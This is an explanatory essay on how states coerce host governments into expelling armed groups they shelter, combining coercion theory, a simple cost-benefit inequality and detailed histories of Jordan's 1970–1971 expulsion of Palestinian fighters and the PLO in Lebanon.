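# How states have been pressed into expelling armed groups they shelter

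## How pressure on a host state is meant to work

Armed groups that fight one state often train, command their fighters and recover in another, beyond their enemy's normal reach. Such territory is a sanctuary, and the country that contains it is the host state, whether its government invited the group, tolerates it or wants it gone. The state under attack can enter the sanctuary and fight the group itself. It can also become a coercing state, one that uses threats, punishment or withheld benefits to make the host government act against the group. Turkey did this in 1998, when it threatened Syria with war and Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK. Other attempts have failed, and some have backfired.

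In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), a study of seventy years of Israeli policy toward its neighbors, Pearlman and Atzili gave the name "triadic coercion" to the use of military threats or punishment against a host state to make it stop a group on its soil. The three parties are the coercing state, the host and the group. Fraiman's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Not in your backyard*, calls nearly the same thing "transitive compellence."

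In an earlier article with the same main title, Fraiman (2010) lists some of the obstacles to fighting the group directly: the group has no clear address, the attacker does not know the terrain or the people, and sending forces in violates another state's sovereignty, whereas the host's own police and soldiers are already there. In *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, Atzili uses the Israeli case to explain a further reason for a strong state to target the host. Direct threats seldom deterred such groups, and pressure on a government moved the conflict back to a contest between states, which Israel knew how to dominate.

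The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force works only where nobody's cooperation is necessary. An air strike can destroy a camp, but keeping it empty for ten years takes border guards, informers and courts, which the host state controls.

The coercing state wants the host to change something it is already doing or allowing. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, coined the word compellence for this, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting. A state can make a deterrent threat and then wait, as when it lays a minefield and leaves the next move to the other side. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can put off complying forever, and often the punishment has to begin first and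 continue until the other side gives way. The coercing state also has to specify a stopping point, because an order to go back, unlike an order to stay put, leaves open how far.

Compellence fails more often than it works. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) collects counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the method, and stronger states achieved their compellent aims 36 percent of the time. None of these counts is specific to hosts of armed groups, but there is little reason to expect better odds with hosts, because the armed group is a third party that can act on its own plans.

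### Willing and able

A host government may fail to act against an armed group either because it does not want to or because it wants to but cannot.

Pressure makes most sense against a host state that is able to act against an armed group but unwilling to. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* gives the example of Pakistan under the military ruler Zia-ul-Haq, whose intelligence service backed Sikh separatists in India in the 1980s. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, had India's intelligence service form two teams for covert action inside Pakistan, one to hit general targets and one to hit the separatists. The heads of the two services eventually agreed that both sides would stop. Zia had enough control over his state to keep Pakistan's side of the agreement.

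Egypt in the early 1950s was the opposite case. Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held territory, and Israel struck Egyptian state targets in return. According to Pearlman and Atzili, both King Farouk's monarchy and the officers who overthrew it wanted the raids to stop, but neither had the policing power or the authority in the Gaza Strip to stop them. The strikes achieved nothing until Gamal Abdel Nasser consolidated his rule after the 1956 Suez War. Theories of bargaining tend not to account for hosts like this, because they are built on the assumption that a government can carry out whatever it signs. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* points out that a government that intends to keep a deal may still have to impose it on armed subjects who want to break it. One of its examples is the 2013 invasion of Malaysia from the Philippines by followers of the Sultan of Sulu.

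A host that is willing and able to expel an armed group mostly needs a request and some evidence. Some hosts are neither, and pressure on them has to overcome both their unwillingness and their inability.

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a host state is able to expel an armed group, partly because a host that doesn't want to act can say that it can't. Fraiman thinks outsiders accept this claim too readily, and notes that Pakistan's offensive in the Swat valley surprised many observers who had doubted that the army could mount it. Pearlman and Atzili put more weight on real incapacity. They argue that pressure can work only on a host with enough regime strength, meaning a cohesive government with institutions that can carry out its decisions on its own territory.

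In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. One ground, which IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case* (2016) reproduces, was that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A host accused of breaking this rule will dispute that it knew, and the proof lies on land it controls, which is why the court was prepared to rely on indirect evidence.

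The law is much less settled on what the victim may do about a breach. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may use force in self-defense against a group inside another country if the government there will not or cannot stop the attacks. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, sets the doctrine beside two approaches that tie the attack to the host itself. One attributes the attack to the host, and the other relies on a clause in the UN's Definition of Aggression about states that send armed bands abroad. Lawyers have argued over this for years, and they are usually divided into "restrictivists" and "expansionists," a picture O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019) call simplistic. After Israel's 2025 strike on Hamas leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, still found the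 doctrine's status and scope deeply contested. Even on a generous reading, it allows force only against the group, so a state could not use it to justify bombing the host's power stations until the host acts.

### The host's choice as an inequality

For a host that could act, the question is whether complying costs less than refusing. One line of algebra holds most of the argument. It is a deliberate simplification and not a formula from the scholars above, although its terms draw on their work. An able host complies when

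**(p1 − p2) × C + R > V + A**

- p1 is the chance of punishment if the host refuses.
- p2 is the chance of punishment if the host complies.
- C is the cost of the punishment to the host.
- R is any reward for complying, discounted for the chance that it never arrives.
- V is the group's value to the host.
- A is the cost of acting against the group.

A host that refuses keeps V but expects to lose p1 × C, while a host that complies gives up V, incurs A, receives R and still expects to lose p2 × C. Complying is the better choice when the inequality holds. C includes only future punishment, because complying cannot undo damage already done.

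V and A together make up what Fraiman calls the cost of compliance. V is high when host and group share an enemy and the group is an easy way to hurt that enemy. It can also be negative if the group drags the host into fights the host does not want. A depends on the group's strength relative to the host's army and on how many of the host's own people would side with the group. In the preface to *Triadic Coercion*, Pearlman and Atzili report that relations between hosts and groups ranged from patronage to hostility, and that the regime's concern for its own survival usually drove them more than its professed ideology did. A coercing state that considers only the threat it faces from the group will misjudge both V and A.

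Take an invented case in which p1 is 0.6, p2 is 0.1, C is 100, R is 15, V is 20 and A is 35. The left side is 0.5 × 100 + 15 = 65 and the right side is 20 + 35 = 55, so the host complies, but the margin is narrow. Each further row of the table changes only one term from its starting value.

| Change | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 55 | Complies |
| p1 falls to 0.4: the threat looks like a bluff | 45 | 55 | Refuses |
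| p2 rises to 0.6: punishment looks certain to be no less likely after compliance | 15 | 55 | Refuses |
| C falls to 50: the host finds other trading partners | 40 | 55 | Refuses |
| R falls to 0: the coercing state offers nothing | 50 | 55 | Refuses |
| V rises to 40: the host needs the group for a coming war | 65 | 75 | Refuses |
| A rises to 60: the group recruits and arms | 65 | 80 | Refuses |
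| A falls to 15: the host's army gets training and helicopters | 65 | 35 | Complies |

### Punishment that comes anyway

The p2 row deserves the most attention because a bigger threat does not solve the problem it shows. When p1 and p2 are both 0.6, the difference between them is zero, and multiplying it by a larger C still gives zero. The left side would stay at 15 even if the coercing state threatened ten times the damage.

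The missing element is assurance, a credible promise that the punishment will not come if the host complies. Schelling had said that every coercive threat needs one. Pauly argues that later scholars and officials took it for granted, and that it is difficult to supply because the steps that make a threat believable tend to make the promise less so. An army massed on the border raises p1, but it can also look as if it will invade whatever the host does. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, traces the credibility of assurances to power and a reputation for restraint, and a state cannot acquire such a reputation in the middle of a crisis.

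A host can expect punishment after complying even if the coercing state is sincere. It may face several demands backed by the same sanctions, so that giving way on one brings no relief. It may face several coercing states and satisfy only one of them. Or its concession may reveal how much it had been hiding and lead to another demand. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and acted accordingly. Pauly's four main cases all concern nuclear programs, so applying them to armed groups is an inference. But hosts have the same worries, since a government accused of sheltering militants is usually accused of other things too.

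Assurance does not have to be perfect to work. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 after long American and British efforts to convince Muammar Qaddafi that disarming would not be followed by an attack. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him, which gave every other government a reason to raise its estimate of the chance of being attacked even after complying.

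Pressure can also fail by damaging the host's ability to act. Suppose the coercing state bombs a weak host. C rises from 100 to 120, because the host now expects worse. But the bombs also wreck barracks and roads, divide the cabinet and make any move against the group look like obedience to the enemy, so A rises from 35 to 80. The left side is now 75 and the right side 100, so the host is worse off than before and further from complying. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, says in New Lines Magazine's *Does Israel Prefer Weak Neighbors?* that militias allied with Iran take advantage of states' weakness to embed themselves and gather power. Scholars dispute how closely weak states and armed groups are linked in general. The arithmetic stops applying once a government cannot reach the group's territory, because it can no longer choose whether to act against the group.

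### The levers

A lever is any means of changing the host's choice. Most levers move one term on purpose and another by accident.

| Lever | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Military threats and strikes | Raise p1 and C | Raise p2 and A |
| Sanctions, or a halt to aid and supplies | Raise p1 and C | Raise A if the state decays |
| Monitoring and shared evidence | Raise p1 for a host that only pretends to comply | Expose the coercing state's sources |
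| Guarantees, and separate penalties for separate demands | Lower p2 | Lower p1 if they look like weakness |
| Aid, trade, diplomatic recognition | Raise R | Reward hosts for having a group to expel |
| Training, equipment, joint border patrols | Lower A | Strengthen a host that may not act |
| Protection from the group's revenge | Lower A | Tie the coercing state to the regime |
| A way to save face, such as a secret deal | Lowers A | Makes compliance harder to check |
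| A settlement of the quarrel in which the host uses the group | Lowers V | Costs the coercing state something it wanted |

Pauly argues that lifting sanctions is the end of a punishment and belongs under p2 in the inequality, although diplomats often describe it as a reward. The distinction matters in practice because a host that doubts the sanctions will ever end needs a reason to believe that they will, and adding a bribe does not give it one.

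Withholding supplies can force a state to comply without any fighting. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Schelling recounts that President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies and withdrew, but few host states depend that heavily on the state pressing them.

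Bhutan illustrates the other side of the inequality. Separatists from northeastern India had settled there in the 1990s, and the government ignored them because they did not threaten it and its army might not have been able to drive them out. From 1999 the militants began to endanger Bhutan's own stability, which lowered V. India applied diplomatic pressure, and it was possible throughout the talks that it would act alone. But it also trained the Bhutanese army and held back from strikes that would have embarrassed the king. In December 2003 Bhutan launched its first military operation in 140 years, with Indian logistical and medical help, and removed the groups. South Asian Voices counts this as successful coercion of a strong, cooperative host. It could equally be seen as help to a friendly state, in which the threat played a minor part.

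The table includes monitoring because a host can pretend to comply. It can, for example, close one camp with cameras present and open another in the next valley. If the coercing state cannot tell pretense from compliance, a cheating host runs the same risk of punishment as an honest one, and the gap between p1 and p2 disappears. The enforcement problem is that the host can break its promise in secret. Schelling observed that when compliance takes time, the coercing state needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can renew. In his example, the British bombed Arab villages to stop raids, and their terms included a fine and human hostages, apparently so that later enforcement would not require more bombing.

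### How much to ask for

The size of the demand also changes V and A. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models a coercing state that chooses its demand without knowing how determined its target is. A larger demand gains more if the target accepts it, but the target is more likely to refuse. More powerful states are tempted to ask for more, so they don't necessarily get their way without war more often than weaker ones. In 1939 Stalin demanded bases, islands and a new border from Finland and barely moved from his opening terms. Finland refused, and he got the land only after a war that killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

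Demands on a host usually fall into four kinds. Expulsion tends to be the easiest to meet, because the host only has to make the group leave and can describe the departure as voluntary. Disarmament leaves the fighters in the country and requires the host to take their weapons, which they may resist by force. Arrest means jailing people whom part of the public may regard as heroes, and then holding them while their comrades try to free them. Extradition adds the humiliation of handing them to the enemy, and the risk that they will reveal what the host did for them. The demands generally get harder to meet in this order, but a government may find it far easier to hand over one unpopular foreigner than to expel an army of ten thousand.

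Expulsion is the easiest demand for a host state to meet, but it also achieves the least. Expelled fighters can still fight, and they often set up in another sanctuary, a move known as displacement. India's trouble with Bhutan had begun in a similar way. The militants were in Bhutan because Indian operations at home had driven their leaders abroad.

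## Jordan and the Palestinian fighters, 1967–1971

Between September 1970 and July 1971, Jordan killed, captured or drove out the Palestinian fighters on its territory, after Israel had spent more than two years punishing it for their raids. It is doubtful that Israel's pressure caused this, because King Hussein backed down to the fighters several times while Israel was punishing Jordan, and turned on them once they threatened his throne.

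In the war of June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank, which Jordan had annexed in 1950. About 300,000 Palestinians fled across the Jordan River to the East Bank, which was all that remained of the kingdom. The CIA's *The Palestinians and the Fedayeen as Factors in the Middle East Situation* (1971) estimated that Palestinians then made up over 40 percent of the East Bank's population. The defeat discredited the Arab governments as champions of the Palestinian cause, and guerrilla groups took over that role. Their fighters were known as fedayeen, Arabic for those who sacrifice themselves. The largest group, Yasser Arafat's Fatah, claimed to want only to fight Israel. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), a smaller and more radical group under George Habash, also wanted to bring down conservative Arab monarchies, including Jordan's. Most of the groups belonged to the Palestine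 Liberation Organization (PLO), which Fatah came to control in 1969.

Fatah first tried to fight from inside the West Bank. Arafat went there with about thirty men to build networks around Nablus and then Ramallah, but Israeli forces broke up the networks. Abalos (2013), in *The Palestinian Resistance Before Black September*, puts the Palestinian groups' losses there in 1967 at over 200 casualties and 1,000 arrests. The groups moved their bases to the East Bank, mostly to Karameh, a small town with a refugee camp a few kilometers from the ceasefire line.

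Hussein had not invited the Palestinian fighters. Jordan had tried and failed to stop raids into Israel before 1967, and in February 1968 its army surrounded Karameh and demanded that the fighters leave. The crisis ended a day later with the fighters still there, according to Palquest's *Battle of al-Karama, 21 March 1968*.

### Karameh

In March 1968 Fatah bombed a bus carrying schoolchildren through the Negev desert. Hussein tried to forestall Israeli retaliation by sending a secret message through the US State Department, expressing deep regret and asking for information to help him find the bombers. Israel ignored the message (Ashton 2006, *Pulling the Strings*).

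On 21 March about 15,000 Israeli troops crossed the river to destroy the base at Karameh. The PFLP's men withdrew, in line with the guerrilla doctrine of retreating from a much larger army. According to the Oxford teaching site Learn Palestine, Arafat kept some 200 fighters in the town because another retreat so soon after 1967 would have devastated morale. The Israelis destroyed the base and 175 homes, but Jordanian tanks and artillery in the hills above the valley killed 28 of them and wounded 69, losses that Israel had not expected. About 100 Palestinian fighters and between 61 and just over 80 Jordanian soldiers also died.

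Fatah got most of the credit, although the Jordanian army had done most of the fighting. Around 5,000 volunteers asked to join Fatah alone, and Abalos cites estimates that the movement as a whole grew from 5,000 fighters in 1968 to 12,000 in 1969. Arafat became chairman of the PLO in February 1969. Army officers resented all this. Hazem al-Nusseibeh, a Jordanian minister at the time, later told Ashton that the PLO might have forestalled the crisis of 1970 by acknowledging the army's part. Hussein could not safely oppose such popular men, and two days after the battle he declared that "we are all fedayeen." Israel had meant to weaken the group but made it much harder for the host to confront, and that difficulty is the term A in the inequality.

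### The reprisals

The raids and counter-raids continued. On 4 June 1968, after artillery fire from Jordan had hit the Israeli town of Beit Shean, Israeli aircraft struck Irbid, the main city of northern Jordan. On 4 August they bombed the area around Salt, nineteen miles from the capital, Amman. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council* (1969) gives both governments' accounts of the Salt raid. Israel described the targets as two terrorist bases, one of them Fatah's headquarters, while Jordan reported an attack on civilians that killed 34 people and seriously wounded 82. Israel's representative also said that Jordan was responsible for the attacks from its soil and that Israel had repeatedly called on it to end them.

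In *Resolution 256* (1968), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attacks and warned against repeating them. The following April, *Resolution 265* (1969) deplored new air attacks on Jordanian villages.

Israeli bombing drove the fighters toward the center of the kingdom. After Karameh they shifted their bases to the hills around Amman. When Israeli aircraft hit camps on the edges of towns, they moved again, into refugee camps and crowded city districts that Israel would find harder to bomb. There they built a state within a state, with their own military police and courts. They set up checkpoints, extracted taxes from shopkeepers and refused to use Jordanian license plates. Twice they kept Hussein and his brother, Prince Hassan, out of their strongholds. The CIA judged that as Israel's fences and patrols made crossing the river more dangerous, the fighters put their energy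 into securing a privileged position inside Jordan.

Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, defended the reprisals in his memoirs, writing that without them Jordan would have reached an accommodation with the fighters. He may have been right that Jordan would have tolerated the fighters' raids for longer if Israel had not retaliated. But each reprisal also showed King Hussein's Palestinian subjects that he could not protect them, and Ashton concludes that the more Israel punished Jordan, the less able the king was to rein in the fighters.

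Hussein also had little reason to think that Israel wanted him to survive. Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, said privately that he would have preferred the PLO's previous leader as ruler in Amman, and the British Foreign Office reported in 1968 that Israel regarded the king as expendable. Allon did tell the British that Israel had assured Hussein in February 1970 that it would not take advantage if he moved troops into Amman against the fighters. This assurance was useful, but it did not cover what the Iraqis or Syrians might do.

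Israel achieved more when it demanded only quiet along the ceasefire line. In the summer of 1969 it breached the East Ghor Canal, which irrigated Jordan's side of the valley, and refused to permit repairs until Jordan complied. The CIA's *King Husayn's Dilemma Growing Sharper* (1970) describes the king's response as his first, tentative effort to impose meaningful restraints. In May 1970, when Fatah tried to shell Israeli units near a stretch of canal under repair, Jordanian troops cleared three of its camps. Israel could easily see whether the line was quiet, and Hussein could get water by keeping it quiet, without expelling anybody.

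### Why Hussein kept backing down

The first serious confrontation came in November 1968, when the government tried to disarm the refugee camps. Fighting broke out in the Wahdat camp in southern Amman, and Hussein moved tanks into the city and announced on the radio that the government would halt "treacherous activities designed to split the nation," as JTA's *Hussein Puts Down Rebellious Guerrillas, Tells Them to Focus on West Bank* reported. He then reached an agreement with the fighters that nominally put them under some government control but in practice left them considerable autonomy. Country Studies' *The Guerrilla Crisis* describes it as a compromise in the Palestinians' favor.

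Hussein tried again on 10 February 1970, with twelve decrees that required the fighters to obey Jordanian law. Nobody had warned the army. Clashes killed 60 people, huge crowds demonstrated in Amman, and within two days Hussein had frozen the decrees. On 18 February the fighters issued almost identical rules of their own, but they would enforce these themselves. The settlement of 22 February was vague about who would do the enforcing. The fighters ignored the settlement, and Hussein did not respond. This was the enforcement problem one level down, since he could get promises from the groups but had no way to make the groups keep them.

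In June 1970 gunmen attacked King Hussein's motorcade. The army shelled refugee camps around Amman in retaliation, and the PFLP took 68 foreigners hostage in two hotels. To get the hostages released, Hussein dismissed his uncle, who commanded the army, and his cousin, who led an armored division. JTA's *Uneasy Quiet in Jordan; Future in Hands of Guerrillas* reported that the crisis had almost toppled him.

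Hussein had several reasons for caution besides the fighters' popularity. Iraqi troops, who supplied the fighters, had been in Jordan since the 1967 war and numbered at least 20,000 by 1970. In May 1970 the CIA considered fear of these troops a major reason Hussein would use his army only as a last resort. It also doubted that his soldiers, many of them Palestinian, would fire on other Palestinians. Hussein also had the example of Lebanon, where the government's attempt to restrict the fighters in 1969 brought down the cabinet and left them freer to act than before. He may have judged his chances accurately when he hesitated, although his failed crackdowns made them worse.

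### September 1970

In late July 1970 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, accepted an American plan for a ceasefire with Israel, and King Hussein did the same. Their acceptance brought the two men closer and infuriated the Palestinian fighters. At a Palestinian congress in Amman at the end of August, the radicals called for the overthrow of the monarchy. On 1 September the PFLP made another attempt on the king's life.

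Even then, Hussein did not strike immediately. JTA's *Hussein Caves in Under Iraqi Pressure to Halt Harassment of Guerrillas* reports that Iraq threatened to intervene unless his army stopped firing on the fighters, and that an Israeli commentator considered his government's reply close to surrender.

On 6 September the PFLP hijacked three airliners. It flew one to Cairo and two to Dawson's Field, a disused airstrip near the Jordanian city of Zarqa, and brought a fourth to the airstrip three days later. The hijackers released most of the passengers, blew up the aircraft while the international press filmed, and kept 54 hostages. Jordan's army was unable to stop them. Its chief of staff, who favored restraint, tried to resign on 9 September because he had lost control of his forces, according to an account from the Palestinian side on Learn Palestine.

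Hussein appointed a military government on 15 September. He had planned to attack the next day but waited until the 17th, because his sister-in-law's fortune-teller in London had warned against the 16th. Tanks drove into Amman that day. The army had expected the operation to take 48 hours, but the fighters held out in house-to-house combat and declared the area around Irbid liberated.

On the night of 18–19 September units of the Palestine Liberation Army, a force under Syrian control, crossed the northern border. Syrian armor followed on the 20th, with Palestine Liberation Army markings hastily painted on the tanks. Gubser and Fischbach's *Jordanian Civil War (1970–1971)* puts the Syrian force at up to 200 tanks, while Abalos gives 300 armored vehicles and over 16,000 men. The outnumbered Jordanians fell back and lost Irbid. Hussein asked for air strikes, Israeli ones if necessary, but none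 came. On 22 and 23 September Jordanian tanks and aircraft drove the Syrians out. The Syrian air force did not interfere because Hafez al-Assad, the defense minister, had kept it on the ground.

Fighting continued in Amman, and other Arab governments wanted it stopped. Nasser arranged a ceasefire, which Hussein and Arafat signed in Cairo on 27 September. It required both sides to withdraw from the cities under the supervision of an Arab truce commission. Israeli observers thought these terms favored Arafat, because his men could secretly return. But Nasser died the day after the signing, and the Palestinian fighters lost the one leader who could have united the Arab states against Hussein again.

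### Clearing the rest

Hussein made Wasfi Tal, a hard-liner, prime minister on 28 October. Tal said publicly that he wanted a partnership with Fatah and that only certain elements were breaking the Cairo agreement. Meanwhile, he exploited the quarrels among the groups and pushed them out of one town after another. In February 1971 the CIA reported that raids on Israel from Jordan had nearly stopped, and that a third to a half of the commandos seemed to have given up, at least for the time being.

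By the spring the remaining fighters held only the wooded hills between Ajloun and Jerash in the northwest. The army besieged them there from April and launched its final assault on 13 July. It killed or captured most of them, and others fled to Syria. Over fifty, many of them wounded, crossed the Jordan River on 19 July and surrendered to Israeli soldiers.

Estimates of the dead vary widely. The CIA believed early in 1971 that the fighters had lost several hundred men. In *Jordan in the Struggle for Its Own Survival, 1967* (2022), Sorby puts the Palestinian dead at about 3,000 for September alone, including civilians. Riedel, a former CIA officer, counts between 3,000 and 4,000 dead fighters in *Fifty Years after "Black September" in Jordan* (2020), along with 537 Jordanian soldiers and 600 Syrians killed or wounded. His figure for the fighters equals at least a third of the commandos American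 analysts thought were in Jordan, so it probably includes armed militiamen from the camps. He calls the civilian toll sizable but unknown.

### Why Hussein acted

Israeli punishment does not explain the timing well. The reprisals of 1968 and 1969 came before two of King Hussein's retreats, and by May 1970 the CIA was describing the level of cross-border attacks as low. Hijackings and attempts on Hussein's life, not Israeli raids, set off the September offensive. Punishment contributed indirectly by driving the fighters into Amman, where they and the monarchy could not coexist for long. Israel could hardly have planned on that result, because the confrontation might just as easily have ended with the PLO or a pro-Iraqi regime in power.

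The case that outside backing helped Jordan is stronger. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw the Syrian invasion as a Soviet challenge and believed that American and Israeli moves had defeated it. *U.S. Joint Military Contributions to Countering Syria's 1970 Invasion of Jordan* (Mobley, 2009) documents extensive American preparations to intervene. Two aircraft carriers and their escorts gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Israel reinforced its front with Syria. Building on this picture, one historian called Hussein "a puppet in search of a puppeteer," and another described Israel as Jordan's guardian.

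Ashton argues the reverse, that Hussein was the one doing the manipulating. He shows that the king warned American officials about Syria and that they did not believe him. When Hussein asked on 16 September what the United States would do if Syria attacked, the American ambassador cabled home that "the King wants his hand held." Hussein began his offensive the next day without any American promise of rescue.

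When the Syrians invaded, Hussein's request for air strikes went from the British embassy to London, then to Washington and then to Israel's ambassador. Israel replied with seven questions, which the Americans took a day to answer. The most important was whether Hussein would accept Israeli ground troops. He would not allow them on Jordanian soil because he suspected they would stay. He had some grounds for this, since Dayan thought that if Israel went into Irbid, it would be difficult simply to give it back. On 22 September the Israeli cabinet met for five hours and decided only to keep its options open, while Jordan's own forces were already driving the Syrians back. Israel helped only by providing some intelligence and massing troops near Syria.

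Ashton argues convincingly that Jordan's army was responsible for the outcome. His claim that Hussein directed events is harder to accept. Hussein understood his neighbors better than Washington did, but he did not control them. He spent part of the battle at a house outside Amman, unable to find out what was happening, and on 21 September he wanted the Syrians bombed immediately and did not care who did it.

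Fear of Israel or the United States may have influenced Assad. He said later that he had wanted only to protect the Palestinians and had withheld his aircraft to avoid escalation. Many historians think he was letting a rival in the ruling party fail, and two months later he seized power. Gubser and Fischbach add that he and Hussein were in direct contact. These motives are compatible, and if Assad wanted to avoid escalation, he was presumably considering who might escalate the conflict.

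Iraq's inaction raises the same difficulty. Riedel argues that the Americans and Israelis did almost nothing, and that a Jordanian deception kept the Iraqis out. Jordanian intelligence forged an American plan for a devastating air attack on Iraqi forces and had an agent sell it to Iraq's embassy in Turkey. When the crisis came, a Jordanian commander told the Iraqi military attaché that the Americans were ready to carry it out. The story comes from the memoir of Jack O'Connell, a CIA officer close to Hussein. He heard it years later from Abud Hassan, an Iraqi defector who had run the operation for Jordanian intelligence. Ashton attributes Iraq's restraint to a power struggle in Baghdad. If Riedel is right, American power mattered even though Washington did almost nothing, because a forged plan for an attack by a weak country would not have frightened Iraq.

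American and British arms had also helped rebuild Jordan's army after 1967, and Pakistani officers had helped train it. Hussein sent one of them, Pakistan's future ruler Zia-ul-Haq, to inspect the Syrian front, and Zia reported that Jordan could hold it alone. Outside backing therefore helps explain how Jordan could win, but not why Hussein decided to fight.

The threat to Hussein's throne explains why he expelled the fighters, except that he had been in danger since 1968 and danger alone had led him to compromise. The PFLP had tried to kill him, and the radicals openly wanted to overthrow him. Fatah's intentions are less clear. Arafat's deputy insisted that Fatah had never wanted to take over in Amman, but Jordan's former intelligence chief said that a PLO official had told him in 1973 that there had been a plan to move against the king on 19 September.

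By September 1970 compromise had become dangerous too. King Hussein's officers were furious at his concessions, and the CIA had warned in May that they might take over the country themselves. Many Jordanians and some prosperous Palestinians had tired of the fighters' behavior. In the inequality, V had been negative for some time and was now falling fast, because every month that the fighters stayed increased the chance that either they or the army would remove the king. A war with them still looked likely to do great damage, but he could no longer safely put it off.

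The army proved more loyal than many had feared. Riedel reports that only 300 soldiers and one senior officer defected to the fighters. Sorby counts about 5,000 Palestinian soldiers who either defected or took off their uniforms and went home. The two figures are compatible if most of the 5,000 went home. Palestinian civilians largely stayed out of the fighting. Jordan had what Pearlman and Atzili call regime strength, meaning a cohesive government and an army that obeyed it, but neither the CIA nor Hussein could be sure of this until the shooting started.

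### The price

Kuwait and Libya cut off their financial aid to Jordan, and Syria closed its border and airspace to Jordanian traffic. Jordan's relations with other Arab states recovered only gradually, mostly after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Jordan's civil war had also narrowed Hussein's base of support and deepened the division between Palestinians and East Bank Jordanians. Israel's border with Jordan was now quiet, and Israel suffered none of these consequences.

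On 28 November 1971 Black September gunmen shot Wasfi Tal dead at the entrance to the Sheraton Hotel in Cairo. The organization was named after the month of the offensive. Ashton describes it as a group set up to avenge the attack on the fighters, and Riedel as a code name under which Fatah itself operated. Egypt's new president, Anwar Sadat, freed the killers. In 1972 Black September attacked the Israeli team at the Munich Olympics, where eleven Israelis died. ADST's *Jordan's Black September, 1970* (2015) also mentions the group's killing of the American ambassador to Sudan and his deputy in Khartoum in 1973.

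After Jordan expelled them, the fighters regrouped in Lebanon, whose government had already failed once to control them, and fought Israel from there for another decade. The PLO's leaders had not wanted to settle in Syria, where, Sorby writes, the regime would have welcomed them only as clients and not as an independent movement.

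## Lebanon and the PLO, 1969–1983

Lebanon's army tried and failed to suppress the Palestinian fighters in the spring and summer of 1969, a year before King Hussein's offensive in Jordan. The PLO kept its Lebanese sanctuary until 1982. Israel raided and bombed Lebanon because of the sanctuary and invaded in 1978, but no Lebanese government expelled the fighters. In 1982 Israel invaded again and besieged Beirut until the PLO agreed to leave. The Lebanese government's main role during the siege was to relay messages.

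By custom, Lebanon's president and army commander were Maronite Christians and its prime minister was a Sunni Muslim. An order to attack the Palestinians, who were mostly Sunni, needed the consent of politicians whose voters admired the fighters. *Sanctuary and Survival*, a history of the PLO in Lebanon (Brynen 1990), cites a newspaper survey from November 1969 that found over 80 percent of Lebanese supported the fighters. Egypt and Syria were also pressing Lebanon to leave them alone.

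On 3 November 1969 the Lebanese army's commander, Emile Bustani, signed the Cairo Agreement with Yasser Arafat in the presence of two Egyptian ministers. Lebanon promised to help the fighters reach the Israeli border, to agree on crossing points with them and to safeguard their road to the Arqub, a district in the southeast. PLO police would regulate weapons inside the refugee camps. In return the PLO agreed to control its members and stay out of Lebanese affairs. The text, reprinted by Brynen, also affirmed that the Lebanese authorities would keep all their powers throughout the country, although other clauses gave up some of those powers.

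Kamal Jumblatt, a leader of Lebanon's Druze minority who became interior minister, tried to make the agreement work. He banned shooting across the border and carrying arms in towns, and in May 1970 he estimated that 85 percent of the security problems with the PLO were solved. Israel counted 150 incidents in the border area in 1969 and 410 in 1970, and about 60 percent of the 1970 incidents involved gunfire, rockets or mortars across the border.

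### Israeli pressure on a divided country

Israel had begun punishing Lebanon before the Cairo Agreement. In December 1968 its commandos landed at Beirut airport and blew up more than a dozen civilian aircraft, two days after gunmen who had come from Beirut attacked an Israeli airliner in Athens. In January 1970 Israel's chief of staff threatened harsher measures unless Lebanon halted the fighters, and in May Moshe Dayan predicted that southern Lebanon would face the same ruin as the east bank of the Jordan. By then 15,000 to 30,000 villagers had fled the south.

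The raids divided the Lebanese. Christian parties demanded more loudly that the fighters leave, and in March 1970 gunmen from the largest of these parties, the Phalange, ambushed a guerrilla funeral procession and killed ten people. The PLO sought protection from leftist and Muslim parties, which formed a coalition called the Lebanese National Movement. After Jordan expelled the PLO, the group made Lebanon its headquarters and had more to defend there. When the army fought the Palestinians again in 1973, the PLO's Lebanese and Arab allies forced the government to return to the terms of the Cairo Agreement.

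Civil war broke out in April 1975 between the Christian militias and the National Movement, and the PLO joined the National Movement's side. Brynen points out that the Palestinians aggravated Lebanon's divisions but did not create them, since the country had fought a civil war over many of the same issues in 1958, before the PLO existed. In 1976 the army split, and a mainly Muslim faction called itself the Lebanese Arab Army. Syria, until then the PLO's patron, sent in troops that June to stop the PLO and its allies from winning, and the troops stayed. The PLO and its allies still came out of the war controlling West Beirut and much of the south. By the early 1980s the PLO employed perhaps 8,000 civil servants and ran ten hospitals, and Israeli sources put its armed strength at 20,000.

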